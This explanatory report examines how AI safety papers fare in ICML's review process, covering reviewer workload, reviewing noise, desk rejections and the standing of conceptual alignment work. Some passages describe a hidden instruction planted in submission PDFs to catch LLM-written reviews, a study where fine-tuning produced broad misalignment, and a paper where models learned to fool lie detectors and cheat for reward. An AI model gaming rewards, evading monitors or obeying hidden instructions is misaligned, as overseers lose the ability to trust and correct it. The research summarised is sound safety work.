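# How AI safety research fares in ICML's review process

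## How ICML reviews papers and who does the reviewing

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is an annual conference on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data. The 43rd conference took place in Seoul in July 2026. Researchers go to ICML to present their work, but its role as a publisher matters to them at least as much. In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final, formal version of a piece of research. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that researchers often rate conferences like ICML as highly as journals, or higher.

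AI safety research is work on aligning, interpreting, evaluating or securing AI systems to prevent misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), misuse and loss of human control. Some of it is conceptual alignment work, which rests mainly on argument, definitions or abstract mathematics rather than experiments with models. ICML's 2026 call for papers listed safety as one topic under "trustworthy machine learning", alongside fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability. A safety paper therefore goes through the same review as a paper on optimisation or robotics. Most papers enter through the main track, ICML's ordinary route for research. A much smaller track, with its own reviewers, takes position papers, which argue for a view about the field.

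### From abstract to decision

Authors submitting to the main track in 2026 had to register a title, an abstract and a complete list of authors by 23 January on OpenReview, the website ICML uses for reviewing. After that date they could add or remove a co-author only with the organisers' approval. The paper was due five days later. Its main text was limited to eight pages, with unlimited references and appendices, and it could not include the authors' names because ICML keeps authors and reviewers anonymous to each other. Authors could still post a preprint with their names on it, provided they did not advertise it as an ICML submission.

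Reviewers bid on the papers they wanted to read, choosing from lists shaped by an affinity score, which estimates how well a paper fits a reviewer's expertise. In 2026, authors could also insist that no reviewer use a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, on their paper, and the matching of reviewers to papers had to follow this choice.

Reviewers then had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March. ICML asked them to rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, their confidence from 1 to 5, and the paper overall from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The overall scale has no neutral score, so a hesitant reviewer has to choose between 3 (weak reject) and 4 (weak accept), and ICML asked reviewers to use both sparingly.

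Authors answered their reviews between 24 March and 7 April. They wrote a rebuttal, the reviewer could follow up, and the authors could reply once more, each in at most 5,000 characters. Reviewers had to acknowledge the rebuttal and later explain in writing whether it had changed their minds.

From 31 March the reviewers also discussed the paper with its area chair, who oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs recruit extra reviewers when needed, monitor the quality of reviews and write a summary called a meta-review. Senior area chairs discuss borderline cases and try to keep decisions consistent. They also help the program chairs, of whom there were four in 2026, make the final decisions. In the position paper track, two track chairs decide instead. Authors heard the result on 30 April, and PMLR published the *Proceedings of the 43rd International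 Conference on Machine Learning* (2026) on 29 September.

ICML now publishes the original submission, anonymous reviews and discussion for every accepted paper. For a rejected paper, these become public only if its authors choose. Outsiders who want the acceptance rate for a field such as AI safety can therefore count its accepted papers but have no full list of the rejected ones.

### Submissions and workload

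ICML submissions rose 277% in three years, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. Submissions to CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, grew by 112% over the same period. Attendance is a rougher measure of ICML's growth, but the figures go back further. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 2,429 attendees in 2017 and 5,019 in 2018. Attendance then stayed below 11,000 until 2026, when 20,456 people came in person and general registration sold out for the first time.

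ICML's submission total for 2026 is either 24,661 or 23,918, depending on whether it includes position papers. The fact sheet labels the larger figure "main conference track", but Kim and colleagues, several of whom ran the 2026 review, count the 743 position papers as a separate track. ICML accepted 6,552 papers from the two tracks together, or 26.6%. Neither source gives a separate rate for safety papers.

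In the main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, an average of 5.2 per reviewer and 3.8 per paper. Three reviews for each of the 24,661 papers would have required only about 4.4 from each of roughly 17,000 reviewers. ICML planned for the heavier load. Its guidance on peer review set a target of five or six papers per reviewer and offered no reduced loads.

Dividing all submissions by the 1,728 area chairs gives an average of about 14 papers each. Lei Mao, an area chair, reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (Mao, 2026) that he had 16, substantially more than any previous conference had given him, and that he found the work hard to fit around his job. He recommended one of the 16 for acceptance. At the conference-wide rate, about four would be accepted, but a single batch is far too small to show that anything had gone wrong.

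Many ICML reviewers are early in their careers. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and chairs after the 2026 conference, and of the 1,452 who gave their position, 37% were PhD students and 33% were faculty. Most of the others were industry researchers or postdocs. Reviewers most often said they had reviewed for two or three earlier rounds of ICML or its closest peers, NeurIPS and ICLR. The survey was voluntary, and reviewers whom ICML had honoured for good work were more likely to respond, so the full pool may be less experienced than the respondents.

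In a post on its 2026 policies, ICML said that the pool of high-quality reviewers had grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. Its larger remedy for the shortage was to require authors to review. It also asked authors with several papers to rank them by quality. Area chairs received a warning to look again at papers where the author's ranking differed sharply from the reviewers' scores.

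### Reciprocal reviewing

ICML requires every submission to name at least one qualified author who agrees to review for the conference. One person can fill that role for at most two submissions, a cap that ICML introduced in 2026. Anyone with four or more submissions must also review, even if no paper has named them. The program chairs reserved the right to lower that threshold to three if they ran short of reviewers.

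A submission is exempt from the first part if none of its authors is qualified. It is also exempt if every qualified author is already the named reviewer on two other papers, or is serving as an area chair, senior area chair or organiser. People in those roles are also exempt from the second part.

If authors ignore either part, the organisers desk-reject their paper, which means turning it down for breaking a rule without judging its merits. They may also desk-reject the papers of a reviewer who delivers late or writes a grossly inadequate review, even if no paper had named that person as its reviewer. A paper stays in review if its authors named a colleague in good faith and later learned that the colleague does not qualify.

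To qualify, a person needs research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and must have been a primary author on at least two peer-reviewed papers at related conferences or journals. ICML names fifteen examples of these venues, including NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, and lets people judge for themselves what "primary author" means in their subfield.

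In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues present the rule as a way for authors to give back for the reviews they receive. At the 2026 averages, a paper needs 3.8 reviews and a reviewer writes 5.2. A reviewer who covers one paper therefore supplies more reviews than it needs, but one who covers two, as the cap allows, falls short of the 7.6 they need. Exempt papers supply no reviews, so volunteers and other authors have to make up the difference.

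Exempt papers matter for safety research because many people enter the field by unusual routes. Independent researchers, and participants in the short fellowships that train newcomers, may have written preprints, workshop papers or long posts on research forums but fewer than two peer-reviewed papers. A team made up entirely of them can still submit, claim the exemption and receive a full review, but its members would ordinarily not join the reviewer pool. At the end of January 2026, the organisers checked registered reviewers against the criteria and removed those who fell short, while keeping the option of relaxing the criteria if they needed more reviewers.

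Judging from the rules, the reviewer pool seems to contain fewer people with this background than the authorship of safety papers does, so a safety paper would be more likely to reach a reviewer trained in a neighbouring area. The survey by Kim and colleagues cannot confirm or refute this, because it sorts reviewers by career stage and experience, not by research topic. The effect disappears in the common case where a fellow writes a paper with an established mentor, because the mentor is qualified to serve as the reviewer and may well know the subject better than the fellow does.

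### The 497 desk rejections of 2026

Tying papers to reviewers gave the organisers a way to punish bad reviewing, and in 2026 they used it on a large scale. That year ICML ran two policies on LLMs. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using them at all. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its related work, or to polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers placed nobody under the ban who had asked for the permissive policy. (For those willing to work under either, they made some of the assignments at random, as part of an experiment.)

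To detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of each submission, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The instruction was readable by a machine but invisible to a person looking at the page, and it told any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the output into the review form would submit the phrases without knowing it. A person checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews written under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

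The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of those reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not the named reviewer on any paper still under consideration, so no papers were rejected because of them. The first version of the post linked the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. The organisers corrected it on 26 March, but copies with the original wording survive.

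The organisers deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their assigned papers. Some area chairs then had to find replacements partway through the process. Mao lost one of his 16 papers as a result.

The figure of 506 is a minimum for the number of reviewers who broke the rule. The trick was easy to evade and was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and the organisers expected it to catch only careless copying. The later survey points to a much higher number. Of the respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM anyway, and ICML had already excluded the people it caught from taking part. Respondents who acknowledged questionable use often blamed the workload.

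The penalty also applied to co-authors, most of whom presumably did not know what their colleague was doing. If a small team has only one qualified member, what happens to its paper depends partly on how that member reviews five or six unrelated papers. A team with no qualified member avoids this risk, even though the rule is meant to make authors contribute.

### Limits on papers without a reviewer

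Other conferences have started to treat exempt papers as a separate problem. The clearest case is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which for its 2027 edition allows each author at most one paper on which no author is a qualified reviewer. It also limits each author to 20 papers in total, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before.

ICLR published figures to support the first limit. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who reviewed papers or oversaw reviewing. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these. The rest went to full review and were accepted at about half the rate of papers that had such an author. Leaving aside desk rejections among the other papers, a submission from this group was a little over a third as likely to be accepted as one from outside it.

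These figures cover a very mixed group of papers. ICLR says that many were clearly low quality or machine-generated and that many others were excellent. Because ICLR compared author lists with the final list of reviewers and chairs, the group also includes papers by teams whose members were qualified but did not serve. So the lower acceptance rate does not show that reviewers hold newcomers' papers to a harsher standard, nor does it show how safety papers by newcomers do.

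If submissions had followed the 2026 pattern, the limit would have affected about 8% of them. That is about 40% of the papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, because those papers had authors who submitted more than one of this kind. Under the limit, three independent safety researchers who wrote three papers together could submit only one, unless a qualified colleague joined the others. ICLR concedes that this tempts researchers to trade in "gift authorships", and that the rule may also restrict established researchers from other disciplines who publish outside its listed venues. That could easily include a philosopher who works on alignment.

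Despite the limit of one paper per newcomer, ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, according to Hiemstra (2026). Hiemstra also shared a post by Denny Zhou saying the conference had received more submissions than in all its earlier years combined. Both claims come from social media posts, not official counts. The limit did not cap the number of newcomers, although the total might have been even higher without it.

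CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has adopted the same one-paper limit for 2027 and caps each author at 25 papers. ICML's 2027 program chairs have announced new peer review policies with their call for papers, so the 2026 rules may not apply to papers due on 22 January 2027.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the strictest scheme. It received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no publication record it could find. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), in force since October, ties the number of papers that get reviews to the number of available reviewers. Papers that bring a qualified reviewer or chair get reviewed. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and those that lose miss that round of review regardless of quality.

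## How far a decision depends on chance

Two careful reviewers can score the same paper differently, for example because one finds the idea original while the other knows an older paper that makes it look minor. Some reviewers also mark harder than others. An ICML paper usually gets only three or four reviews. The choice of reviewers hardly matters when nearly every qualified reader would accept the paper or nearly every one would reject it, but many papers fall in between. In the ICML 2026 data that Kim and colleagues analysed, the average paper scored about 3.3, between weak reject (3) and weak accept (4), so replacing one reviewer per paper could plausibly have changed many decisions.

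Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. They had chaired the 2014 edition of NeurIPS, ICML's sister conference, and worked from about 6,000 of its review scores. Their model treats each score as a sum:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal view of this paper

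The variance in review scores was 1.28 for reviewers' shared judgement of a paper, 0.24 for each reviewer's leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion that other reviewers did not share. Organisers can correct for leniency, because it affects everything a person reviews. Personal opinion made up about half of the remaining variation.

### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence tested how far NeurIPS decisions depended on chance. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees with different reviewers and area chairs. Authors wrote a rebuttal to each committee, and NeurIPS took the paper if either committee accepted it. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, as Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

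| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers each committee accepted | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 39% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed on roughly three papers in four, which is better than chance, but most of that agreement was about rejections. Each turned down about half of what the other accepted, so they chose very different programmes. The 2014 figure of one half is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee, but the 2021 experiment, with five times as many papers, produced almost the same figure. Although NeurIPS had grown about fivefold between the two experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no sign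 that its decisions had become more arbitrary.

These results are old and come from another conference. ICML does not appear to have run the same test. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, writes that only the two NeurIPS experiments directly measure how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. In one of its other experiments on reviewing, ICML tested in 2020 whether the order in which reviewers join a discussion affects the outcome. The trial covered about 1,500 papers and 2,000 reviewers (AIhub, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process*, 2020). According to Huang, it found no evidence that whoever opens the discussion has an outsized influence.

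Huang's own estimate is more recent, though indirect. He fitted a statistical model to ICLR's public scores and decisions from 2017 to 2025, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. The true figure may be higher, because the model gave 21.9% disagreement with four simulated reviewers per paper, while the 2021 NeurIPS experiment found 26.6% once he excluded withdrawn papers. Going from two reviewers to four cut the simulated disagreement by only 5 to 8 percentage points. ICML, with 3.8 reviews per paper, probably has a similar amount of noise, but nobody has measured it.

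Repeatable decisions would not necessarily be good ones. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. They also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Review scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the 680 rejected papers that they traced. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

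### Asking authors to rank their own papers

ICML's self-ranking scheme is meant to find the papers whose scores are least reliable. Authors know their own work well but have an incentive to praise all of it. Asking them to rank several of their papers partly solves this problem, because they cannot rank every paper first.

Right after the 2026 deadline, each author with two or more submissions could rank them. Once the first scores were in, a procedure called the Isotonic Mechanism adjusted the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them consistent with the author's ranking. ICML gives the example of four papers with average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, whose author ranks the paper with a 4 above the one with a 7. The procedure gives both of those papers 5.5 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. When several authors rank the same paper, the procedure runs once for each of them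 and averages the results.

ICML then sorted papers into a few categories by the size of the gap between the original and adjusted scores. In the example, the gap is 1.5 points for the two middle papers. Area chairs saw the category but not the direction of the gap, so they did not know whether the authors thought the reviewers were too harsh or too generous. They could reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer.

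The scheme grew out of pilot studies at ICML that began in 2023. For the first, ICML invited all its authors to rank their own submissions and promised that their answers would not affect decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. Review scores before rebuttals differed only slightly between the two groups, at 4.80 and 4.50 on a ten-point scale. For 42.2% of authors, the paper they ranked last scored at least as high as the one they ranked first.

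To test whether the adjustment made scores more accurate, the researchers adjusted one randomly chosen review score for each paper and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. Rankings therefore help predict other reviewers' scores, but those reviewers may make the same mistakes, so Su, Collina and colleagues looked at citations in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025). Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. Some of that difference could come from authors promoting their favourites more.

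Weijie Su, who devised the mechanism, took part in the pilots and was ICML's integrity chair in 2026. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that authors might rank their papers differently once rankings have consequences. For example, an author might give a low rank to a paper likely to be accepted in order to help a borderline one. They also discuss the worry that the method helps prolific authors most. Only 24.3% of authors in 2023 had more than one submission, although 77.0% of papers had at least one such author. A team of newcomers with a single paper gets nothing from the method. When they wrote in May, a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and they expected to report on it later in the year.

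### The 2026 experiment on language models

ICML has better evidence on whether its rules about LLMs change decisions. From the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had allowed reviewers some use of LLMs, the organisers picked 1,686 at random and gave them only reviewers who were under the complete ban. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in outcomes. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32.

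The organisers also randomly assigned reviewers who were happy with either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on the 940 papers that both groups reviewed. The permissive policy led to longer reviews, by about 7% in the comparison of papers and 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly better in the first comparison and no better in the second.

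Many reviewers broke the rules, under the permissive policy as well as the ban, so the experiment compared two policies rather than reviewing with and without LLMs. In Kim and colleagues' survey, which drew 1,486 responses, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited. Reviewers who broke the rules often cited their workload and uncertainty about what was allowed. The policies still had some effect on behaviour. In a sample of reviews from the randomised reviewers, an AI-text detector classed 48% of those under the ban as human-written, against 35% of those under the permissive policy.

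The experiment did not test whether ICML's decisions were right or whether a second committee would have repeated them. In the comparison of 940 papers, the average difference between the two groups' scores was near zero because disagreements about individual papers cancelled out. The published confidence interval implies that the gap between the two groups' scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the step from weak reject to weak accept.

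### Trying again

Authors can submit a paper elsewhere after an unlucky rejection. If chance alone decided acceptance and every conference accepted 26.6% of submissions, as ICML did in 2026, a paper would have about a 60% chance of being accepted within three submissions (1 − 0.734³).

Papers differ in quality, so a rejection is some evidence that the next attempt will fail too. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about an 18% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 50% for a paper that one committee accepted. The figure for rejected papers was also 18% in 2021, excluding withdrawn papers. At that rate, a paper would have about a 40% chance of acceptance over two attempts, compared with 46% if decisions were pure luck. A paper that fails repeatedly is more likely to be weak, and its results may lose their novelty while it waits. However,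 authors can use the reviews to improve a paper between attempts. The NeurIPS figures don't capture this because both committees read the same version.

Eric Price recalls in *The NIPS Experiment* (2014) that one of his papers was rejected three times before it won best student paper at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms.

Each resubmission needs new reviewers. If acceptance were pure chance, authors who gave up after three rejections would submit each paper 2.3 times on average, which at 3.8 reviews per submission comes to almost nine reviews per paper. ICML warns of a cycle in which noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. The extra submissions then add to reviewers' workload.

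### Complaints about scores in 2025

Some authors think chance plays a role in decisions that seem to contradict the scores. *ICML 2025 Review Controversies Spark Academic Debate*, an online forum summary by CSPaper, collects several reports of such decisions. Haifeng Xu, a professor at the University of Chicago, said ICML had accepted his paper with an average score of 2.75 and rejected three that averaged 3.0. Another researcher said an area chair had rejected her paper without explanation although every reviewer supported it.

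These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the result, and they do not show how common such cases are. A gap of 0.25 is also tiny, equivalent to one of four reviewers scoring a paper one point lower. ICML does not ask area chairs to rank papers by average score. In its 2026 instructions, it tells them to base recommendations on what the reviews contain, and allows them to go against the reviewers' consensus if their reasoning is "extra solid". That answers Xu's complaint better than the other one, since ICML also asks area chairs in those instructions to give clear arguments whenever they recommend rejection.

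### Noise and bias

Safety papers go through the same noisy process as other papers, so a rejection is not by itself evidence of bias against the field. If five papers each had an independent 26.6% chance of acceptance, all five would be rejected about 21% of the time. A small safety group could easily have all five papers rejected in a year without any reviewer being hostile to its subject.

Even though review is noisy, some differences between fields may be systematic. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers that scored around 5.0 in 2026, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was about 6 percentage points. This is not necessarily unfair, because reviewers may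 score more generously in some areas than in others, and area chairs may rightly allow for that. Xu and colleagues do not know whether ICML shows the same pattern.

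## Which safety papers get in, and the complaint about conceptual work

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten large AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics were nine times as common as safety papers in 2020, but by 2025 safety papers outnumbered them.

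The percentages cover all ten conferences: four on machine learning and AI in general, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. ICML supplied 11,268 of the papers, 3,330 of them in 2025. Without the ethics conferences, the 2025 share is still 6.4%. If ICML matched that share, it published about 210 safety papers that year, but its share could easily have been higher or lower.

A language model first used titles and abstracts to sort each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A newer version of the model then rechecked the ethics and safety papers with more detailed instructions and dropped those in which ethics or safety was only a minor concern. This cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

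Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable AI systems" against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. This leaves out much work that others call safety, such as making image classifiers robust. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% that way. The rise since 2020 is too steep for the definition to explain, but the 6.4% figure depends heavily on it.

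### What the accepted papers have in common

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave, has 422, and training methods for alignment have 398. Only 28 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted models. That number probably understates interest in these risks, because each paper counts under one main subject, and a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity could count as interpretability.

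About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics (scores that a program computes), compared with 69% of the ethics papers. About 1% of the safety papers study people. Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people and found that none of the 2,182 abstracts names a Black community. They connect this to the field's methods, since researchers have mostly documented such harm by studying people, deployed systems and audits.

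Conceptual alignment work is scarce too. The closest category, agent foundations and alignment theory, has 37 papers in six years. The conferences published 6 of these papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, but the category's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because empirical safety research grew enormously.

These figures seem to include position papers. Silva and Oduro describe their data as main-track papers, but their ICML total for 2025 is 70 higher than the 3,260 main-track papers on ICML's fact sheet (2025). The same sheet lists 73 position papers, so the data probably include nearly all of them.

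### Three papers that succeeded

*Emergent Misalignment*, which ICML accepted in 2025, shows how well an empirical safety paper can fit the conference's expectations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, giving malicious advice and recommending that AI enslave humans. The researchers measured this with automated tests and varied the training data to look for the cause. In the *Peer Review File* for a later journal version, a referee notes in summary that the effect did not appear in a comparison where the user had asked for insecure code. Bad code alone therefore cannot explain the result. A reviewer can assess an experiment like this without having a view on the long-term dangers of AI.

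ICML also accepts safety papers whose main contribution is a proof. One from 2025 concerns reward models, which learn to predict what people would approve of and then provide the score that another system is trained to maximise. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on test data. For a given distribution of data, a low enough error guarantees that the trained system will perform well. But no fixed error level is low enough for every realistic distribution, because training can push the system towards behaviour that was rare in the test data. The result expresses an old worry in alignment, that a system will exploit the flaws in its stated goal, as a theorem that reviewers can check.

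*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It received an honourable mention in 2026, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) gave the reasons in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*. The paper is about training language models against lie detectors that read their internal activity. A model trained this way may learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. The researchers tested this on coding tasks where models could earn reward by cheating, and classified the ways in which models got past the detector. They also proved that a common family of training methods puts no direct pressure on models to disguise their internal activity. Models fooled the detector less when training combined a strong penalty for triggering it with a constraint that kept them close to their original behaviour.

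The award citation praises the paper for combining experiments with proofs and for its practical value in overseeing AI systems, but calls its language about deception and honesty "somewhat anthropomorphic". This objection did little harm because the experiments and proofs hold up whatever one calls the behaviour. A paper whose whole contribution was an account of what honesty means for a language model would have had no experiments or proofs to offset the same objection.

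### Awards from 2024 to 2026

*The Obfuscation Atlas* was one of seven main-track papers that ICML honoured in 2026, two with outstanding paper awards and five with honourable mentions. The program chairs began with 53 candidates, chosen using reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations, and cut the list to 22 for a committee of 11 researchers. One criterion was interest beyond a niche subcommunity, which an alignment paper written for specialists might not meet.

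Which safety papers ICML accepted in 2025 depends on what counts as safety. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists six outstanding papers, including one by Snell and Griffiths on guarantees about how prediction systems will perform in high-stakes use. Under Silva and Oduro's scheme, it would probably count as reliability research.

*You should go to ML conferences* is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much early alignment work appeared. It estimates that about a third of ICML's best papers in one year were relevant to safety or alignment, which is a looser test than Silva and Oduro's. Prizes also go to so few papers that we can't infer much from them about how ordinary safety submissions fare, but they make it hard to argue that ICML dismisses the whole subject.

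### Where a conceptual paper can fail

The organisers of ILIAD, an alignment conference that began in 2024, argue in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that conceptual, abstract and long-term alignment research has no good venue among conventional journals and conferences. They acknowledge that machine learning conferences now publish a great deal of safety work, but find that it heavily favours near-term problems that experiments can address. They think this is partly justified, because today's models allow useful tests that were once impossible. They don't extend the complaint to interpretability, nearly all of which they would leave to existing journals.

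ICML requires authors to support their claims with "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis". A paper that proves a theorem about idealised agents qualifies, but a careful argument without data or proofs, such as one about what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, may not. The reviewer instructions mention theory and experiments only as examples of good support, so a sympathetic reviewer could accept the argument, though a sceptical one could reasonably say that its central claim lacks the required kind of support.

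The scale for the overall score creates a related difficulty. ICML includes "good-to-excellent evaluation" in its description of a 5 (accept) and lists "weak evaluation" as a possible reason for a 2 (reject). In machine learning, evaluation usually means testing a method on data, often against rival methods on a shared benchmark. Reviewers of optimisation theory know that a proof does not need evaluation in the same way. Reviewers may not make the same allowance for an alignment argument, so a missing benchmark result can look like an omission.

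An unfamiliar problem can also lower a paper's significance score. ICML reviewers judge whether a paper addresses an important problem and whether others are likely to build on it. If the problem concerns systems more capable than any that exist, a reviewer has to accept a chain of assumptions about the future before the contribution seems useful. Setting out those assumptions takes up much of an eight-page main text. Long proofs and extra experiments can go in an appendix, but an argument whose steps depend on each other is harder to split up.

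Reviewers also need to know the literature to judge whether an idea is new. Much conceptual work first appeared as forum posts, which a reviewer from another part of machine learning may never have read. Such a reviewer can report low confidence on the review form, where a 2 out of 5 means that they quite likely missed central parts of the paper or do not know some related work. But they still have to give an overall score, and the area chair has to decide how much to weigh it.

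Alignment researchers have given other reasons for avoiding peer review, and these apply to ICML unevenly. One is delay, with four months considered a good turnaround. ICML took about three months from paper deadline to decision in 2026, although authors who miss the deadline must wait a year or submit elsewhere. Another is that reviewers put in too little effort, a complaint that authors in any field could make. A third is a shortage of expert reviewers, which would affect conceptual work more because non-experts tend to raise distracting objections.

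Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write a machine learning paper. PhD students can spend much of their first year or two learning this, partly from supervisors who know what reviewers expect. An independent researcher with an equally good idea may be rejected for presenting it badly. Better reviewers would only partly fix this, and a co-author with experience of the conference might help more.

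### Replies to the complaint

ICML's defenders can point out that its criteria are broader than the complaint suggests. ICML asks reviewers to keep an open mind about significance and originality, and a paper can count as original for offering a new perspective or a better understanding of existing methods. The acceptance of the theorem about reward models shows that theoretical safety work can get in. These points answer the complaint well for mathematical work, but it is still unclear whether purely verbal arguments can get in.

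A harsher reply is that some conceptual papers deserve rejection. The ILIAD organisers report that some academics think alignment researchers do sloppy work, tend to reinvent known ideas and are unwilling to engage with their strongest critics. The organisers also list alignment researchers' complaints about academia, such as that it is slow and too respectful of credentials, and see "substantial truth" in many of the criticisms on both sides. A reviewer is right to reject a paper that presents an established idea from economics or control theory as new.

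Alignment researchers and mainstream ML researchers overlook each other's earlier work. *You should go to ML conferences* suggests that mainstream researchers rediscover conceptual ideas one to five years after they appear on alignment forums and almost never cite the originals, though it acknowledges that this is one person's impression. If the impression is right, one remedy is for alignment researchers to turn their better posts into conference papers, as the post recommends.

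Finding suitable reviewers is hard even for people who believe in this kind of work. For the first issue of their proceedings, the ILIAD organisers assigned papers to reviewers at random, and many reviewers were given work outside their expertise.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, questions the field's standard of evidence. He argues that a safety claim needs stronger support than an ordinary performance claim because it has to rule out rare and possibly catastrophic failures. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim.

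The pilot covered only ten papers, so the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding himself and is preparing a larger study with a second coder. The pilot also had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, where he says independent replication is uncommon too. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result.

The pilot provides little evidence about conceptual work because Navaie drew his papers from training with human feedback, red-teaming, interpretability and robustness. His broader argument could make review harder for safety authors at ICML, since a reviewer who agreed with it would ask them for more evidence than other authors have to provide.

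### Rejected, or never submitted?

The scarcity of conceptual papers might mean that reviewers turn them down, or that few people submit them. Counts of accepted papers cannot distinguish between the two, as a simple identity makes clear:

safety's share of accepted papers = safety's share of submissions × (acceptance rate for safety papers ÷ overall acceptance rate)

Silva and Oduro measured only the share of accepted papers that were about safety. A share of 6.4% could arise if safety papers made up 6.4% of submissions and were accepted at the overall rate, but also if they made up 12.8% and were accepted at half that rate, or 3.2% and at twice that rate. Similarly, the eight or so theoretical alignment papers accepted in 2025 could have come from 32 submissions with a 25% acceptance rate or from 160 with a 5% rate.

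Authors may also adapt before they submit. Someone with a conceptual argument might add an experiment because they expect reviewers to want one, and the paper would then count as empirical. ICML's standards would have shaped the research without reviewers rejecting any conceptual papers. Whether this is a loss depends on the paper, since the experiment could reveal a flaw in the argument or distract readers from a sound one.

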